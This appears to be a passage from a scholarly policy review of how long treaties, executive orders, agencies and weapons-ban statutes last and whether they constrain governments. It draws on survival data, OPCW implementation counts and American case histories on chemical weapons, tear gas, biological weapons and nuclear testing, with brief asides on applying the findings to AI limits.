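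Koremenos also separates duration from depth. The United States accepted coffee quotas, against its own free-market principles, for a few years at a time. It joined the convention against racial discrimination with no end date, but in her view that convention required much less change to existing policy. The shallow-treaty objection therefore applies to survival statistics too. If governments seldom leave treaties that require nothing of them, a treaty's long survival may be a sign that it requires little.

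Swaine raises a more basic difficulty in *Samsons or Methuselahs?*, which is that the State Department's list doesn't record why an agreement ended. The United States may have withdrawn, but the other country may have withdrawn instead, the two may have agreed to stop, or a newer agreement may have replaced the old one. Of these, only an American withdrawal reveals much about American reliability. Nyarko's data count the first START treaty, which expired on schedule in December 2009, as an ending like any other. Nyarko replies that an end date can itself be a sign of mistrust, because a country that doubts its partner will ask for a short term. That must be true of some agreements, but we can't tell which ones from the list.

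Swaine also doubts that presidents choose the treaty form to look committed. American senators insisted on a treaty for the second strategic arms agreement of the 1970s and for the arms agreement that the United States and Russia signed in 2002. If senators insist mainly when they expect large and lasting effects, treaties may last longer because the Senate picked agreements that were going to last anyway. The controls for subject and partner country reduce this problem but don't remove it, since the Senate can still tell an important defence agreement from a trivial one.

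He also points out that agreements can stay on the list after they stop mattering, and calls these "zombie pacts". An agreement also stays on the list when a country breaks it. The treaty on consular relations, for example, remained in force for the United States when Texas executed José Medellín. The list doesn't track domestic anchors either, because a treaty that needs a statute remains in force internationally whether or not Congress passes one.

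Exit counts help explain why agreements end. Schmidt counted 74,255 treaty ratifications by states between 1945 and 2010 and 572 unilateral exits, or fewer than eight exits per thousand ratifications. This is not a yearly exit rate, because states that ratified earlier had more time to leave. It is still far below the fifth of American agreements that dropped off the State Department's list. The two populations differ, since most American agreements have a single partner and are easier to replace. But if unilateral exit is this rare, most of the endings in Nyarko's data were probably expiries, replacements and agreed terminations, as Koremenos and Swaine suspected.

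Other counts of exit are higher. *Exiting Treaties* (Helfer, 2005) found more than 1,500 denunciations and withdrawals between 1945 and 2004. Much of the difference probably comes from what counts as leaving. Under most International Labour Organization conventions, a state that ratifies a revised convention automatically denounces the old one, so a full count of denunciations includes many states that were tightening their commitments. Some counts cover organizations rather than treaties. *Hello, Goodbye* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2019) recorded about 200 withdrawals from 493 international organizations since 1945. It linked them to disagreement among members, the departure of a powerful member and imitation of others who had left, and did not find nationalism to be the main cause.

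These figures measure how often states leave, and a low rate can mean either that states are content or that they are constrained. Schmidt finds that the remaining members ratify fewer agreements with a state that has left, which suggests that states do lose something by leaving. It is harder to tell how much governments weigh that loss beforehand, because the data don't include withdrawals that they considered and dropped.

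### Executive orders

Presidents issued nearly 6,500 executive orders between 1937 and January 2021. Although a president can revoke a predecessor's order with a signature, later presidents have never formally revoked about three-quarters of them. Many of these unrevoked orders had served their purpose within months of signing, and later presidents had no reason to revoke them.

Sharece Thrower's *To Revoke or Not Revoke?* (2017) examines what makes executive orders vulnerable to revocation, using orders issued from 1937 to 2013. Orders were more likely to be revoked when a later president disagreed with the one who had signed them. They were also more likely to be revoked if the signing president's party had controlled Congress at the time, perhaps because presidents facing a hostile Congress write more moderate orders. Both patterns hold in data extended to 2021. On average, about 11 percent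 of orders were revoked in the next presidential term, excluding ceremonial ones such as awards and holiday closures. A new president from the other party raised the chance of revocation by about 4.5 percentage points. Orders signed when one party held both Congress and the White House were about 3 points more likely to be revoked than those signed under divided government.

Presidents have revoked 30 percent of executive orders that tell officials how to behave from now on, compared with 21 percent of those that move, release or set aside government property or personnel, such as orders to sell land, declassify files or send troops somewhere. Party turnover also seems to matter less for this second group, though the data are too noisy to be sure.

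Revoking an order can have little effect once the order has been carried out. In 2015 President Barack Obama ordered police departments to return certain military equipment, including tracked armoured vehicles. President Donald Trump revoked the order in 2017, but by then the police had returned the equipment and much of it was scrap, so hardly anything changed. A rule about future conduct is easier to undo, because the old conduct can resume on the day the rule is revoked. Similarly, in arms control, a government that has destroyed its missiles has to build new ones to get them back, while a government that has only promised not to build missiles can start at once. Most proposed limits on AI are rules about future conduct, so an order implementing one would be of the type that presidents revoke more often.

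The 74 percent survival figure is also less reassuring than it seems, because presidents don't revoke orders at random. They start with the ones they campaigned against. A new administration will focus more on an order that limits what a powerful industry may build than on one that transfers a parcel of land, so an average over both types is a poor guide to whether the first will survive.

### Agencies

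Herbert Kaufman's 1976 study, the best evidence for political scientists' long-held assumption that government agencies hardly ever close, undercounted closures. It compared the American agencies in existence in 1923 with those of 1973 and found that only 27 out of 421 had ended. Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, points out that an agency that opened in 1930 and closed in 1950 appears on neither list, so the comparison left out the agencies most likely to have closed.

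Lewis used the federal government's official manual to identify every agency created from 1946 to 1997, excluding advisory bodies and research institutions. He found 426 and recorded that 251 of them had ended by the close of 1997. The article gives this as 62 percent, but 251 out of 426 is 59 percent. A later article with slightly cleaned data has 250 out of 423, also 59 percent.

Lewis found that agencies created by statute were about half as likely to close in any year as agencies created by executive action. The risk of closure rose by about 67 percent when the president came from a different party than the one in office at the agency's creation. It roughly doubled when one party held both Congress and the White House, since fewer people were then in a position to object. Agencies fared worst when one party created them while holding both branches and the other party later held both,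 which lowered their chance of lasting ten years by about 20 percent. War multiplied the risk of closure by about two and a half, because presidents reorganize the government to fight. Agencies that carry out treaties on weapons may be particularly exposed to such wartime reorganization.

These results fit Tsebelis's argument about veto players, and the statutory advantage resembles the treaty's advantage over the executive agreement. However, both comparisons are vulnerable to selection effects. Congress may write statutes for the agencies it cares about most and leave minor ones to the president, in which case a statute would indicate that an agency already had political support.

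Congress can also protect an agency after creating it. Lewis (2004), in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, looked at agencies whose heads serve fixed terms, whose boards must include members of both parties, which presidents may not reorganize, or which can send budget requests to Congress without the White House changing them first. Such agencies lasted longer than others. He attributes this only partly to the difficulty of passing a repeal. He also argues that a new president's views can differ sharply from the last one's, while the views of the middle member of Congress shift slowly. An agency that presidents cannot easily steer will therefore tend to keep doing roughly what Congress wants, and Congress will have little reason to close it. He had no measure of what the agencies did, so he could not test his assumption that they stayed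 close to what Congress wanted.

Lewis's data end in 1997, and the law on fixed terms has since become less protective. In May 2025 the Supreme Court allowed President Trump to keep members of two independent boards out of office while they challenged their dismissals. Someone designing an AI agency today could not count on fixed terms to offer the same protection as in Lewis's period.

The two studies do not cover the age at which agencies are most at risk. Using the same data, Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, found that the hazard rose after an agency's creation, peaked at about five years, and then fell. This fits neither the old view that new agencies are the most fragile, because they have had no time to win supporters, nor the view that they are safest when new, because the coalition that made them is still in power.

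They explain this by how politicians learn. Agencies seldom make the news, and then usually for failures, so lawmakers find out slowly whether they have created a good one. Closing an agency is expensive and nearly impossible to reverse, so it makes sense for them to wait at first. After a few years, enough may have gone wrong to justify closure. If an agency gets through that period without a disaster, politicians have some reason to trust it. The model also predicts that agencies are safer when the government is short of money, because closing one costs money up front. The data support this, although politicians who want to close an agency usually say it will save money.

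The shape of this curve bears on whether rules gain strength with age. Weak commitments dropping out early can by itself produce a falling hazard, as the last section's example showed, but not a rising one, so these agencies' situation must have become more dangerous in their first years. The learning model is one explanation. Another is that at about five years, many agencies first face a president who did not create them. The fall after the peak might come from growing support or from the earlier loss of weak agencies.

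Elections affect agencies differently in a parliamentary system, where one party or coalition normally controls both the legislature and the ministries. *The Politics of Agency Death* (James, Petrovsky, Moseley and colleagues, 2016) followed Britain's executive agencies from 1989 to 2012. These are semi-separate units of government departments that ministers can generally create and close without an act of Parliament. Ministers tended to close agencies that earlier ministers had created, especially those with heavy press coverage. Missing performance targets did not make an agency more likely to be closed, and the replacements performed no better. Agencies that earned more of their own income were somewhat safer. A treaty office normally has no customers to charge, so it would rarely have this protection.

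### What formal survival leaves out

Closing an agency often changes less than the statistics suggest. Lewis counted an agency as terminated if it lost its name and changed its functions, even when most of its work continued elsewhere, as it usually did. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, it created a smaller board in the Transportation Department to take over the commission's remaining work. The State Department absorbed the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in 1999, but the United States kept its arms control treaties. A treaty partner cares whether somebody still sends the declarations and receives the inspectors, and the survival of a named office is at best a rough guide to that.

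The opposite error, counting a badly weakened commitment as a survivor, is more serious. In these data, an agency that keeps its name but loses most of its staff counts as surviving, as does a treaty that officials have reinterpreted until it forbids very little. None of these counts would capture the Bush administration's narrow reading of the Geneva Conventions in 2002. They also exclude nonbinding agreements.

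Hollowing probably also varies across instruments. A president who dislikes an executive order will usually revoke it. One who dislikes a rule that only Congress can repeal has more reason to leave it in place and cut its budget, stop appointing its officials or interpret it more narrowly. If so, governments are most tempted to hollow out the commitments that look most durable on paper.

A fairly low rate of hollowing out would cancel the treaties' advantage. On the figures above, about 90 percent of treaties and 71 percent of executive agreements are still in force after 20 years. If governments had hollowed out one in five of those surviving treaties but none of the executive agreements, which are easier to end, about 72 percent of all the treaties would still be working, practically the same share as for executive agreements. One in five is only an illustration, and the true rate could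 be much lower or higher. Estimating it would take yearly records of staff, budgets, inspections and licence refusals for each commitment.

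## Cross-national comparisons of implementing legislation

A treaty can stay in force for decades without changing what anyone does, so political scientists test whether treaties affect conduct by comparing many countries over many years. They record which governments accepted a treaty and how they behaved before and after. Nearly all of these studies test the effect of ratification, and few record whether a country also passed a law to implement the treaty, so there is much less evidence on statutes than on treaties. *Implementing International Law* (Berlin 2015) notes that research on compliance has mostly overlooked implementing legislation, even though such laws are meant to make compliance easier.

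### Constraining or screening

The main dispute over whether legal commitments change what governments do began with a rule on foreign payments. Members of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) that accept Article VIII of its charter promise not to restrict payments for current transactions such as imports. They can delay accepting it indefinitely, so researchers can compare governments that have made the promise with those that haven't. In a 2000 article, Beth Simmons found that governments that had accepted Article VIII were less likely to impose restrictions, and she attributed part of the difference to the legal commitment.

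Jana von Stein's *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005) argues that Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's Articles of Agreement may only have separated governments that would have behaved differently from each other anyway. Since 1960 the Fund has asked members to remove their restrictions on current international payments, as far as possible, before they accept the article.

Even if the promise has no effect, a large gap can appear because of which countries choose to accept the article. Suppose that 50 countries with ample currency reserves restrict payments in 10 percent of years and 50 with poor reserves do so in 60 percent, whether or not they accept the article. If 40 of the countries with ample reserves and 10 of those with poor reserves accept it, the countries that accept will restrict payments in 20 percent of years and the others in 50 percent.

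A researcher with data on reserves can compare governments with similar reserves, and the gap disappears. But nobody has data on how determined a government is to keep payments open. Von Stein's model estimates the influence of such unrecorded traits. In effect, it tests whether governments that accepted the article when their circumstances made this unlikely also complied more than their circumstances would suggest. Once she accounted for these traits, the commitment had little effect of its own.

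Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied in the same issue of the journal that von Stein's model relies on strong assumptions about how the unrecorded traits are distributed. When they matched governments that had accepted the article with similar ones that hadn't, most of the original effect remained. But matching can only account for recorded traits, which was von Stein's original complaint, so neither method settles the matter. Simmons and Hopkins make a stronger logical point, that a treaty can both screen governments and constrain them, so proof that it screens them doesn't show that it fails to constrain them.

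Simmons (2010), in *Treaty Compliance and Violation*, explains the difference by timing. The effort of winning a legislature's consent, which Nyarko's signalling argument relies on, comes at the start and can only screen out less committed governments. The consequences of breaking a promise come later and can restrain a government that has changed its mind.

*When Preferences and Commitments Collide* (2009), by Joseph Grieco, Christopher Gelpi and Camber Warren, came closest to testing whether a promise restrains a later government. Among countries whose governments had moved to the left since accepting Article VIII, and so could be expected to want more control over payments, the commitment was still associated with fewer restrictions. This is encouraging, but investors punish payment restrictions whether or not a treaty forbids them, while a government that quietly resumes work on a banned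 weapon faces no such market reaction.

### Human rights treaties and the people who use them

Human rights treaties are a harder test, because other governments lose little when a state mistreats its own citizens. Oona Hathaway's *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (2002) compared 166 countries over nearly forty years on genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberties and women's political representation. Countries with the worst ratings had ratified the treaties about as often as those with the best. Countries that ratified often had worse ratings than their other characteristics would predict. Hathaway suggested that governments sometimes ratify to relieve outside pressure, which lets them do less about the abuse.

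Part of this result may come from changes in how countries were rated. Christopher Fariss argued in 2014 that human rights monitors had become more thorough and stricter, so the same conduct earned a worse score in 2000 than in 1980. Many countries ratified the torture convention during those years. When Fariss adjusted for the changing standard, countries that had ratified it treated people better than those that hadn't. Both results are correlations, because ratification was not randomly assigned.

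Simmons's *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009) describes three ways that ratifying a treaty can have effects inside a country. Ratification can push an issue onto the legislature's agenda, give people a rule to cite in court, and give campaigners a demand that their government has already accepted in principle. Simmons expected little change in stable democracies, which mostly respected the rights already, or in stable dictatorships, where suing or protesting is dangerous and seldom works. She expected the largest effect in partly democratic or changing countries where people have both a reason to press a claim and some chance of winning it. Her results on torture broadly followed this pattern, and independent courts helped.

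She dealt with selection by using outside influences on ratification, such as a country's legal tradition and how many of its neighbours had ratified, to isolate the part of ratification that a government's own plans don't explain. This works only if those influences affect torture in no other way, but neighbours also influence each other's policing and politics.

One of her cases is Japan, which passed an equal employment law in 1985 so that it could ratify the UN convention on discrimination against women. The law only asked employers to make an effort to treat women equally in hiring and promotion. Women's groups and lawyers kept pressing, and in 1997 parliament prohibited discrimination in both. In this case the weak statute gave campaigners a basis for seeking a stronger one, which a simple count of laws would not show.

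People can use a treaty in this way only if they can find out about breaches. Xinyuan Dai, whose theory Simmons summarizes, argues that even a monitoring body without enforcement powers helps when it gives voters new information and enough of them care about the subject. Courts also need proof. In *Best Evidence* (2013), Yonatan Lupu found that ratifying the main treaty on civil and political rights improved respect for freedoms such as speech and religion, but did not significantly reduce torture or political killing. He attributes the difference to evidence, since governments usually ban newspapers openly, while torturers hide what they do. By the same reasoning, a statute that lets citizens sue over a secret weapons programme would do little good unless someone could obtain admissible evidence of it.

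### Counting laws on weapons

International bodies track which countries have passed laws to implement weapons treaties. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the Chemical Weapons Convention, asks members each year what they have put into national law. According to OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025), 166 of the 193 members had reported some legislation as of 31 July 2025. The other 27 had passed no law or had not reported one. In total, 130 members had reported laws covering all the "initial measures", the minimum for a country that has no chemical plants to declare. These measures include a ban with criminal penalties, controls on trade in listed chemicals and jurisdiction over citizens who break the ban abroad.

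| Count | Members with some legislation | Members covering all initial measures |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 142 | 107 |
| OPCW (2019) | 155 | 122 |
| OPCW (2021) | 158 | 118 |
| 2024 | 164 | 128 |
| 2025 | 166 | 130 |

At the average pace since 2013, the other 63 members would need more than thirty years to reach full coverage. The fall between 2019 and 2021 is probably due more to better records than to repealed laws, since OPCW staff had been rereading members' legal texts and members had corrected their earlier answers.

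The figures are based on governments' self-reports. In 2025, 136 members replied, and the OPCW generally kept the old entries for the rest. Kiribati counts as fully covered based on an update from 2010, and the Comoros based on one from 2011. Some governments told the OPCW that they had no complete overview of their own laws on the subject.

The reasons for delay are mostly mundane, such as other priorities, a shortage of people who can draft the law, high staff turnover, and elections that oblige officials to brief new politicians from scratch. The Gambia, Niger and Somalia abandoned their drafts and said they would start again. These reasons are close to what Chayes and Chayes would expect, and they make a missing statute poor evidence of bad intentions. Iceland, which has no army, has only partial legislation.

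Implementing laws can also become outdated when a treaty changes. The 2019 addition of Novichok nerve agents to the Chemical Weapons Convention's lists took effect internationally in June 2020. Five years later, only 82 members had adopted the change in national law or had laws that needed no amendment. Another 12 were working on it, and the other 99, including the 27 without legislation, either had not acted or had not told the OPCW. Drafting explains some of the difference. Laws that refer directly to the convention's lists can change along with them, while those that reproduce the lists in a statute or regulation must be amended separately.

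The UN's figures on Security Council Resolution 1540 contain little information about national law. The resolution, adopted in 2004, requires every state to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other non-state actors, partly through export controls. According to the 1540 Committee's *Briefing to the Security Council* (2025), 185 of 193 states had submitted a report by November 2025. The committee's *Guidelines for Reporting* set October 2004 as the date for the first reports, so the other eight were 21 years late. But a report may describe measures that a state only plans to take, and each state chooses its own format, so the figure of 185 is only a count of documents received. Only 39 states had submitted a voluntary plan of action. In September 2025 the committee approved its first technical guide to export controls, which *1540 in Focus* (2026), a newsletter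 from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), lists as a key milestone. The committee's next comprehensive review is due in 2027.

None of these figures measures whether anyone applies the laws. The OPCW can rate a country's legislation as complete even if the country has never prosecuted anyone or stopped a shipment. The laws also deal mainly with private people and companies, while the worst breaches have come from governments. The OPCW lists Russia as covering all the initial measures. In October 2025, the UK government's *Statement to the 110th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* said that Ukraine had reported more than 10,000 Russian breaches of the convention since the 2022 invasion. Britain is Ukraine's ally, and the OPCW had not assigned responsibility. If the accusation is true, Russia's criminal statute was unlikely to prevent the breaches, because the prosecutors who would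 enforce it answer to the same government. This kind of law would suit an AI limit on private developers much better than a limit on a state's own military laboratories.

### Laws that came with a new penal code

Berlin studied why countries adopt some of these laws. He recorded when each country made genocide, war crimes or crimes against humanity a domestic offence between 1945 and 2011, and found that over two-thirds of states had adopted at least one such law. Using event history analysis, which works like the survival methods applied to treaties but with the passing of a law as the event, he also found that countries that rewrote their whole criminal code were more likely to adopt these offences than countries that didn't.

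Governments started these rewrites to modernize their codes, not to carry out international law. They appointed legal experts to draft the new codes, and the experts included atrocity offences because they thought a modern code should have them. Politicians gave a few articles in a long technical document less attention than they would have given a separate bill. That helps explain why some repressive governments criminalized acts that their own officials might commit. It also helps explain why some governments that strongly supported human rights took decades to add the offences, since the law was a low priority for them until a general reform came along.

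Like the legal rules that former colonies inherited, a genocide law adopted as part of a new penal code is a weaker sign of the government's intentions than one passed on its own. Studying such laws again reduces the selection problem only partly, since governments that modernize their codes may be modernizing their courts too.

Berlin's main case is Guatemala, which adopted its atrocity offences in a new penal code in 1973, during a civil war and under a president who was an army officer. Less than ten years later the army massacred Maya villagers. The 1996 peace settlement brought an amnesty that excluded genocide, so the code's genocide article became one of the few ways to try a former leader. In May 2013 a Guatemalan court convicted Efraín Ríos Montt, who had ruled in 1982 and 1983, of genocide and crimes against humanity. The Constitutional Court annulled the verdict ten days later,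 and he died in 2018 before a retrial had finished.

The law did nothing to stop the killing, but four decades after its adoption in 1973, prosecutors could still bring a charge under it. When they did, it met the opposition it had not faced when it was adopted. A rule that enters national law unnoticed may last a long time partly because nobody has yet tried to use it, so its age is a poor guide to how well it will withstand opposition.

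Berlin and Geoff Dancy tested the effect of atrocity laws across countries in *The Difference Law Makes* (2017). New democracies that already had these laws began human rights prosecutions sooner and completed more trials. The study is one of the few comparisons that measure the effect of the domestic statute itself. However, it measures punishment after a change of regime, which is quite different from restraining a government in office.

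### Too few breaches to compare

Similar statistics would be of little use for chemical weapons, because so few states have used them since joining the ban. Syria's former government did, according to international investigators, and Syria is among the 27 members without a reported law. If Syria and Russia were the only violators, the rate would be one in 27 for countries without a reported law and one in 130 for countries with full coverage. Violations would then be nearly five times as common in the first group, but that difference depends entirely on Syria. Syria joined in 2013 under threat of American air strikes, so both its missing law and its use of chemical weapons could reflect a government that never accepted the ban.

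Where breaches are common enough to count, as with torture, a comparison can estimate the average difference associated with a treaty or a law. But a statute that had a decisive effect in ten countries and none in 150 would look almost useless on average, and the calculation would not identify the ten. It also would not show what happened inside them, such as a minister dropping a plan on legal advice or a licensing officer refusing a shipment. A dropped plan never becomes a breach, so it does not appear in the data. Historians learn of such decisions, if at all, from memoranda, court files and interviews.

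## Case histories of weapons bans in statutes and agencies

American weapons bans are well documented because Congress argued over them in public, defendants challenged them in court, and officials later described the fights they had won and lost. The bans on chemical weapons, biological weapons and nuclear tests each rest on a different mix of statute, agency and routine. The agency that Washington created to advocate for arms control as a whole closed in 1999.

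### Chemical weapons

Congress had voted in the mid-1980s to destroy the old American stockpile, so the Chemical Weapons Convention mainly committed other countries to do what the United States had already decided to do, as Corn and Brenner-Beck point out. Past and present military leaders supported it. So did the chemical industry, which stood to lose more than $600 million in business if the United States stayed out, because the convention restricts trade with non-members. Ratification still took four years. Jesse Helms, the Republican who took over the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in 1995, thought compliance could not be verified and held the treaty back. The Senate consented in April 1997, five days before the convention entered into force, and attached 28 conditions.

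The implementing statute took another eighteen months. According to the Congressional Research Service (2002), the treaty's supporters disliked several provisions that a committee had added and planned to change them when the House and Senate reconciled their versions. Before they could, Congress included the text unamended in a large spending bill in October 1998.

The U.S. *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998* makes the State Department the national authority and has it work with a group that includes the secretaries of Commerce, Defense and Energy. State deals with the OPCW in The Hague, while Commerce collects declarations from chemical firms and handles the inspectors' visits to them. The two departments proposed their regulations together in July 1999, in the Federal Register's *Chemical Weapons Convention regulations* (1999), and State issued its final rule that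 December. Inspectors did not reach American chemical companies until 2000, three years after the convention took effect. The statute sets State's role, but the president chooses by executive order which departments write the rules, so a later president could give Commerce's work to another agency.

Congress also added limits that other members had not agreed to. No sample taken in the United States may go to a foreign laboratory. The president may refuse any inspection that might threaten national security, a power that remains in the U.S. Code. Supporters of the treaty feared that other governments would copy this refusal clause. Nobody knows how much harm the clause would do, because no member requested a "challenge" inspection in the convention's first 25 years. Any member can demand this kind of short-notice inspection at a site where it suspects cheating.

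Other provisions protect companies. An owner can turn inspectors away "for any reason or no reason", and the government must then get a warrant from a judge. An FBI agent accompanies every inspection team, but employees of the environmental and workplace-safety agencies may not, presumably so that a weapons inspection does not lead to fines for unrelated violations. A firm that loses trade secrets to an inspector can sue the US government for compensation. These clauses weaken the treaty but probably make it less vulnerable to domestic opposition, since they remove most of the reasons a chemical company might have had to campaign against it.

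To get a warrant for a routine inspection, the government must show the judge that the convention is in force for the United States. If a president withdrew from the convention, the government could therefore no longer force a reluctant company to admit inspectors. The criminal ban on chemical weapons has its own definitions and would remain in force.

That ban was at issue in *Bond v. United States*. Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, learned that her husband had fathered a child with her friend Myrlinda Haynes. Over several months in 2006 and 2007, Bond went to Haynes's home at least 24 times and spread an arsenic compound and another irritant on her car door, mailbox and doorknob. The chemicals burned Haynes's thumb. Local police did little, but postal inspectors filmed Bond at the mailbox, and federal prosecutors charged her with using a chemical weapon. She received a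 six-year prison sentence.

The statute defines a toxic chemical as any chemical that can cause death, temporary incapacity or permanent harm, and exempts peaceful purposes. Read literally, that covers Bond's powders and many household cleaning products. In 2014 all nine justices voted to overturn her conviction. Chief Justice Roberts wrote for six of them that Congress must state clearly that a federal law of this kind covers ordinary local crimes, and that it had not done so. The other three, Antonin Scalia, Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito, thought Congress had no constitutional power to punish Bond.

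The majority left alone a 1920 precedent, *Missouri v. Holland*, that lets Congress pass laws to carry out a treaty even on subjects normally left to the states. The ruling, which prosecutors prompted by using a law against chemical warfare in an assault case, therefore narrowed the statute's reach without weakening its legal basis. Corn and Brenner-Beck worry that courts could demand similarly clear wording in other parts of the statute, which could hinder inspections as well as prosecutions.

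The convention gave the United States until 2007 to destroy its stockpile of more than 30,000 tons of chemical agent. The country obtained an extension to 2012, missed that deadline too, and destroyed the last munition, a sarin-filled rocket, at a depot in Kentucky in July 2023. Much of the delay came from people who wanted the weapons gone. Residents near the Kentucky depot fought the Army's plan to burn them, and Congress made the Army look for other methods. Neither party seriously proposed keeping the weapons, and members of Congress from the affected states kept the work funded. A later president who wanted chemical weapons would have to build them from nothing, in breach of a criminal statute, which makes this commitment harder to reverse than any other American one in this field.

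### Tear gas and the protected executive order

American forces used tear gas widely in Vietnam, partly to drive fighters out of tunnels. The Ford administration wanted to join the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of poison gas in war, but it did not accept that the protocol covered tear gas. To win over senators who thought it did, President Gerald Ford issued Executive Order 11850 in April 1975. The order renounced the first use of riot-control agents in war, except "in defensive military modes to save lives", such as rescuing downed pilots or controlling rioting prisoners. Arms Control Law's *‘Tear-gas’: authorised at home, banned in war?* (2020) reproduces the order, which also requires the president's approval in advance.

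The Chemical Weapons Convention bans riot-control agents as a "method of warfare". In June 1994 the Clinton administration told the Senate that this ruled out tear gas wherever enemy combatants were present, even to rescue aircrew, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff reluctantly agreed. In 1997 Senator John McCain threatened to vote against the treaty unless the military could still use tear gas to rescue pilots. The White House gave way and told the State Department the matter was settled. Condition 26 of the Senate's consent forbids the president to alter or eliminate Executive Order 11850, which allows tear gas in such rescues.

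Presidents can normally revoke executive orders at will, but the Senate's condition has protected this one for more than half of its fifty-one years. No court has ruled on whether the condition could stop a president determined to revoke the order, but a president who ignored it would make the next treaty harder to get through the Senate. The condition protects a contested reading of the convention, which the administration had itself rejected three years earlier.

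Officials have since criticised the order as too strict. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld told Congress in February 2003 that the rules were a "straitjacket". Two months later American soldiers fired on Iraqi demonstrators and may have killed as many as 14. The Los Angeles Times' *Treaty Complicates Crowd Control* (2003) reported defence officials' complaint that troops could shoot into a crowd but not gas it. The complaint is fair in that case, but the usual answer is that soldiers under fire can't tell tear gas from a deadlier gas and may retaliate with chemical weapons.

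In 2005 Senator John Ensign tried to loosen the rule through the annual defence bill. His draft would have allowed riot-control agents "in combat and in other situations for defensive purposes to save lives". Arms Control Today's *Senate Struggles With Riot Control Agent Policy* recounts that he had to drop the words "in combat and", restate that only the president could give permission, and assure colleagues on the floor that he was changing nothing. The Senate then adopted the amendment 98 to 1. The condition that had kept Clinton from tightening the rule also gave senators a fixed text they could use to stop Rumsfeld's allies from relaxing it. Other members of the convention had not formally challenged the American exception.

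The exception has a diplomatic drawback, although its size is hard to measure. In 2024 the State Department accused Russia of using riot-control agents as a method of warfare in Ukraine. Russian troops were reportedly using the gas to drive soldiers out of trenches, which is forbidden even under the American reading, but a government with no exception of its own could have made the accusation more easily.

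### Biological weapons

President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons on 25 November 1969, more than two years before there was a treaty against them. His advisers saw little military use for germs that act slowly and drift with the wind, and the United States had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. They also feared that American research would show poorer countries how to build a cheap weapon of mass destruction. The Army destroyed its stocks by 1973, and the National Cancer Institute took over laboratories at Fort Detrick in Maryland, the centre of the old programme. Some of the scientists moved to defensive work at an institute the Army kept there.

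A few employees of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) did not carry out Nixon's order. In 1975 a Senate committee under Frank Church learned that they had kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin, enough to kill thousands, in a laboratory storeroom. The agency's own officials had found the toxin and reported it. The order was still in force and nobody had argued that it was wrong, but no outside inspector was checking whether it was followed.

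The Biological Weapons Convention entered into force in March 1975, with no inspectorate. It requires each member to prohibit these weapons on its own territory, but Congress did not pass a criminal law against them until the Biological Weapons Anti-Terrorism Act of 1989, which President George H. W. Bush signed in May 1990. The act was aimed at private people. The American government had by then gone two decades without biological weapons, so the act cannot be what had kept it from building them.

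The American law against biological weapons had gaps at first. In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, a laboratory worker in Ohio with ties to white supremacists, ordered plague bacteria by mail from a commercial supplier. Possessing plague was not a crime unless prosecutors could prove that he meant to use it as a weapon, so they charged him with fraud over the order form. Congress tightened control of transfers the next year. In 2001, after letters containing anthrax had killed five people, it made unjustified possession a crime in itself. The FBI concluded that the letters came from Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the Army's defensive institute. He killed himself before he could be tried, and a National Academies panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove the case. If the FBI was right, the most serious breach of the American ban was committed by a scientist in the defensive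 research program that the ban permitted.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention on the day it opened in April 1972 and was one of the three governments that kept its records. The biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov and others persuaded the leadership that new genetic engineering techniques had military promise, and some officials did not believe that the United States had really ended its own weapons program. Around 1974 the government set up Biopreparat, nominally a civilian pharmaceutical organization, to develop and produce biological weapons alongside the military's own laboratories. Ken Alibek, its deputy director until 1992, wrote in *Biohazard* that it employed more than 30,000 people at its peak. Soviet diplomats meanwhile assured other members of the convention that their country had no such weapons.

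In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat and kept to that story for thirteen years. American officials suspected the truth but had no right to inspect the city and could not prove it. The secret began to come out in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain. President Boris Yeltsin banned the programme in 1992. Russia then let British and American visitors into some civilian sites but never into its main military laboratories.

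Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union had a statute implementing the biological weapons ban in the 1970s, but they differed in who could find out about a breach. In Washington a Senate committee could make the CIA publicly disclose its toxin within a few years, while in Sverdlovsk the KGB took the victims' hospital records. On paper, Biopreparat was the kind of office a treaty would need, with scientists, a budget and a civilian purpose, but the Soviet government used it to hide the violation.

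### Nuclear testing without a treaty in force

The United States carried out its last nuclear explosion on 23 September 1992. Nine days later George H. W. Bush signed an energy spending bill that limited testing. He disliked the limit, but he was campaigning for re-election and the bill also paid for a particle accelerator in Texas. The testing clause, sponsored by Senators Mark Hatfield, James Exon and George Mitchell, stopped all tests for nine months, allowed at most fifteen more by September 1996, and banned testing after that unless another country tested.

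President Bill Clinton extended the moratorium on nuclear testing in 1993 and never conducted any of the fifteen tests the law allowed. In 1996 he signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions. India and Pakistan tested in May 1998, which ended the American statutory ban under its own terms, and the Senate rejected the treaty in October 1999 by 51 votes to 48. Since then no statute or treaty in force has barred the United States from testing underground, though a 1974 treaty limits the size of the explosions. Every president has still kept the moratorium.

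Part of the explanation is the stockpile stewardship programme, which Congress created in 1993. The weapons laboratories at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia had used explosions for decades to check that warheads worked and to train designers. A ban threatened their main scientific work and their budgets, and in earlier decades their directors had been among the most effective opponents of a test ban. In its early years the programme received about $4.5 billion a year, which paid for very large computers, machines that X-ray an imploding mock warhead, and a stadium-sized laser at Livermore. Scientists compare the results with data from more than a thousand past explosions. Each year the laboratory directors and the commander of the strategic forces report whether the warheads are reliable and whether a test is needed.

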